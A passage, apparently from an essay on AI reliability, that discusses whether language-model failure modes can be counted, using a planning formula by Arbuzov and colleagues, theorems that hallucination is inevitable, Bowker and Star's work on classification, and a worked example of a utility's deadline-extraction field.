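Arbuzov and colleagues avoid the impossibility by limiting their claims to a single deployment patch, where they assume the number of failure modes is finite or effectively capped. In support, they cite evidence that models behave differently in different domains, but acknowledge that none of it measures how many modes a patch contains.

If inputs and outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many input-output pairs, and therefore finitely many possible failures. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 different texts of 1,000 tokens. An engineer needs a catalogue of perhaps dozens of failure modes, and no theorem shows that a fixed patch has one that small.

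If the catalogue is small, it becomes possible to plan. Their Proposition 2 assumes that the m commonest of C modes account for a share ln m / ln C of the errors at difficult points in an output, and that each remedy removes one mode. To reduce the error rate at those points from e to ε, it is then enough to have

m ≥ C^(1 − ε/e)

remedies, rounded up. With 17 modes, halving the error rate takes five remedies and reducing it by 90 per cent takes 13.

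The assumed distribution is close to that of ErrorAtlas, the machine-built list with 17 categories. Its five largest categories contain 54 per cent of the errors, compared with 57 under the formula, and its 13 largest contain 94 per cent, compared with 91. This gives the formula some support, but ErrorAtlas combines 35 sets of test questions and is not a single patch. Also, few remedies remove a whole category, although some remove parts of several. Arbuzov and colleagues call the formula a planning approximation and leave each team to measure its own failures.

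### Inevitable errors, and how many kinds

Proposition 1 differs from theorems that hallucination is inevitable, though they are easy to confuse. The best known of these theorems are by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024). *Hallucination is Inevitable* defines a formal world in which every input has exactly one correct output, given by a computable function. A model hallucinates in this world if, however long it trains, it gives a wrong output for at least one input.

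The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. A small version has three models and three yes-or-no questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Correct answer | No | No | Yes |

The correct answer to question 1 is the opposite of model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 is the opposite of model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. This diagonal construction also works for an infinite list of models, including every stage of their training, as long as a computer could produce the list.

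With more than two possible answers, the result becomes stronger. The correct answer to each question can differ from the answers given by every model up to that point in the list. For example, model 3 is wrong on question 3 and every later question, so each model makes infinitely many mistakes.

The weak point is that the "truth" depends on the models' answers. Xu and colleagues show that for any such list of models there is some function that all of them get wrong, but it need not be one that anybody wants them to learn. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens the theorem by proving that there is a single standard that every language model fails, even if the standard accepts several answers to a question. But it mainly argues that this does not matter in practice, because the inputs a model gets wrong, even if there are infinitely many,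 can together be so improbable that users almost never meet one.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, reach a similar view of such theorems in general. They sort the theorems by the kind of reasoning that produces the limit, with most proofs by diagonalisation falling under "deduction". They conclude that these results rule out guarantees of 100 per cent security, but that some do not apply widely because they are too specific or depend on unstated assumptions.

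None of these theorems about hallucination determines how many kinds of failure there are. A model that reversed the digits of every number would be wrong on infinitely many inputs, but always in the same way, and one remedy might correct it. In the formal world of Xu and colleagues, a classification with a single category, "the output differs from the correct one", would be complete. A list of the kinds of error can therefore be complete even though errors are inevitable.

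### Classifications in use

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied the classification of diseases, nursing work and people under apartheid. They wrote that an ideal classification follows consistent principles, has exclusive categories and is complete, meaning that it covers everything in its domain. No working system they had examined met these requirements, and they doubted that any could.

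They give a different reason why each requirement is not met in practice. People ignore or misunderstand the principles of classification, or mix several together. For example, a library may follow an official scheme but keep best-sellers on one shelf and lock rare books away. Categories overlap because people disagree about where a case belongs, as doctors do about controversial diseases. Systems remain incomplete because people may have reasons to leave things out. A developer might prefer not to report a new species on a valuable building site, and an unusual case may cost too much to add to a record system.

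Their main example is the International Classification of Diseases, which health authorities have revised about every ten years since the 1890s. It includes only statistically significant diseases and follows at least four overlapping principles. Its compilers also have to deal with different standards for what counts as a cause of death. One culture may accept spirit possession as a cause, while another regards it as superstition.

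The argument rests on cases, so it supports a strong expectation but does not prove an impossibility. It also concerns how people use categories, which we cannot settle by logic. The 28 categories for Lean are defined as a partition, so every error belongs in exactly one. When experts reviewed 240 labels and explanations from the model that checked the categories, they accepted 86 per cent. Wang and colleagues took this as good evidence that people can interpret the categories, but someone who relied on the labels would still often be misled.

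The best reply to Bowker and Star is that a domain can meet their requirements if it is narrow enough and has a fixed standard. Suppose the Calder Bay utility wants its AI system only to fill in one field for each notice, with either the deadline in a set date format or the word "none". The utility has decided in advance what counts as a deadline, and no notice has more than one.

| The notice | The field contains | Result |
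|---|---|---|
| Has a deadline | The same date | Correct |
| Has a deadline | A different date | Wrong date |
| Has a deadline | "None" | Omission |
| Has no deadline | "None" | Correct |
| Has no deadline | A date | Invention |
| Either | Anything else, or nothing | Invalid entry |

The four kinds of failure are exclusive and exhaustive, and a program given the right answers could assign them without judgement. Each is also specific enough to be useful. Engineers can even prove that most invalid entries will never happen. Arbuzov and colleagues cite constrained decoding methods, which set the probability of any token outside the permitted format to zero. A blank field would still be possible if the system broke down.

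This works because the utility has excluded almost everything that made the original summary hard to judge, including emphasis, tone and what the resident wanted to know. It also depends on the standard staying fixed. If the next notice told residents to apply "as soon as possible", someone would have to decide whether that was a deadline before the program could classify anything.
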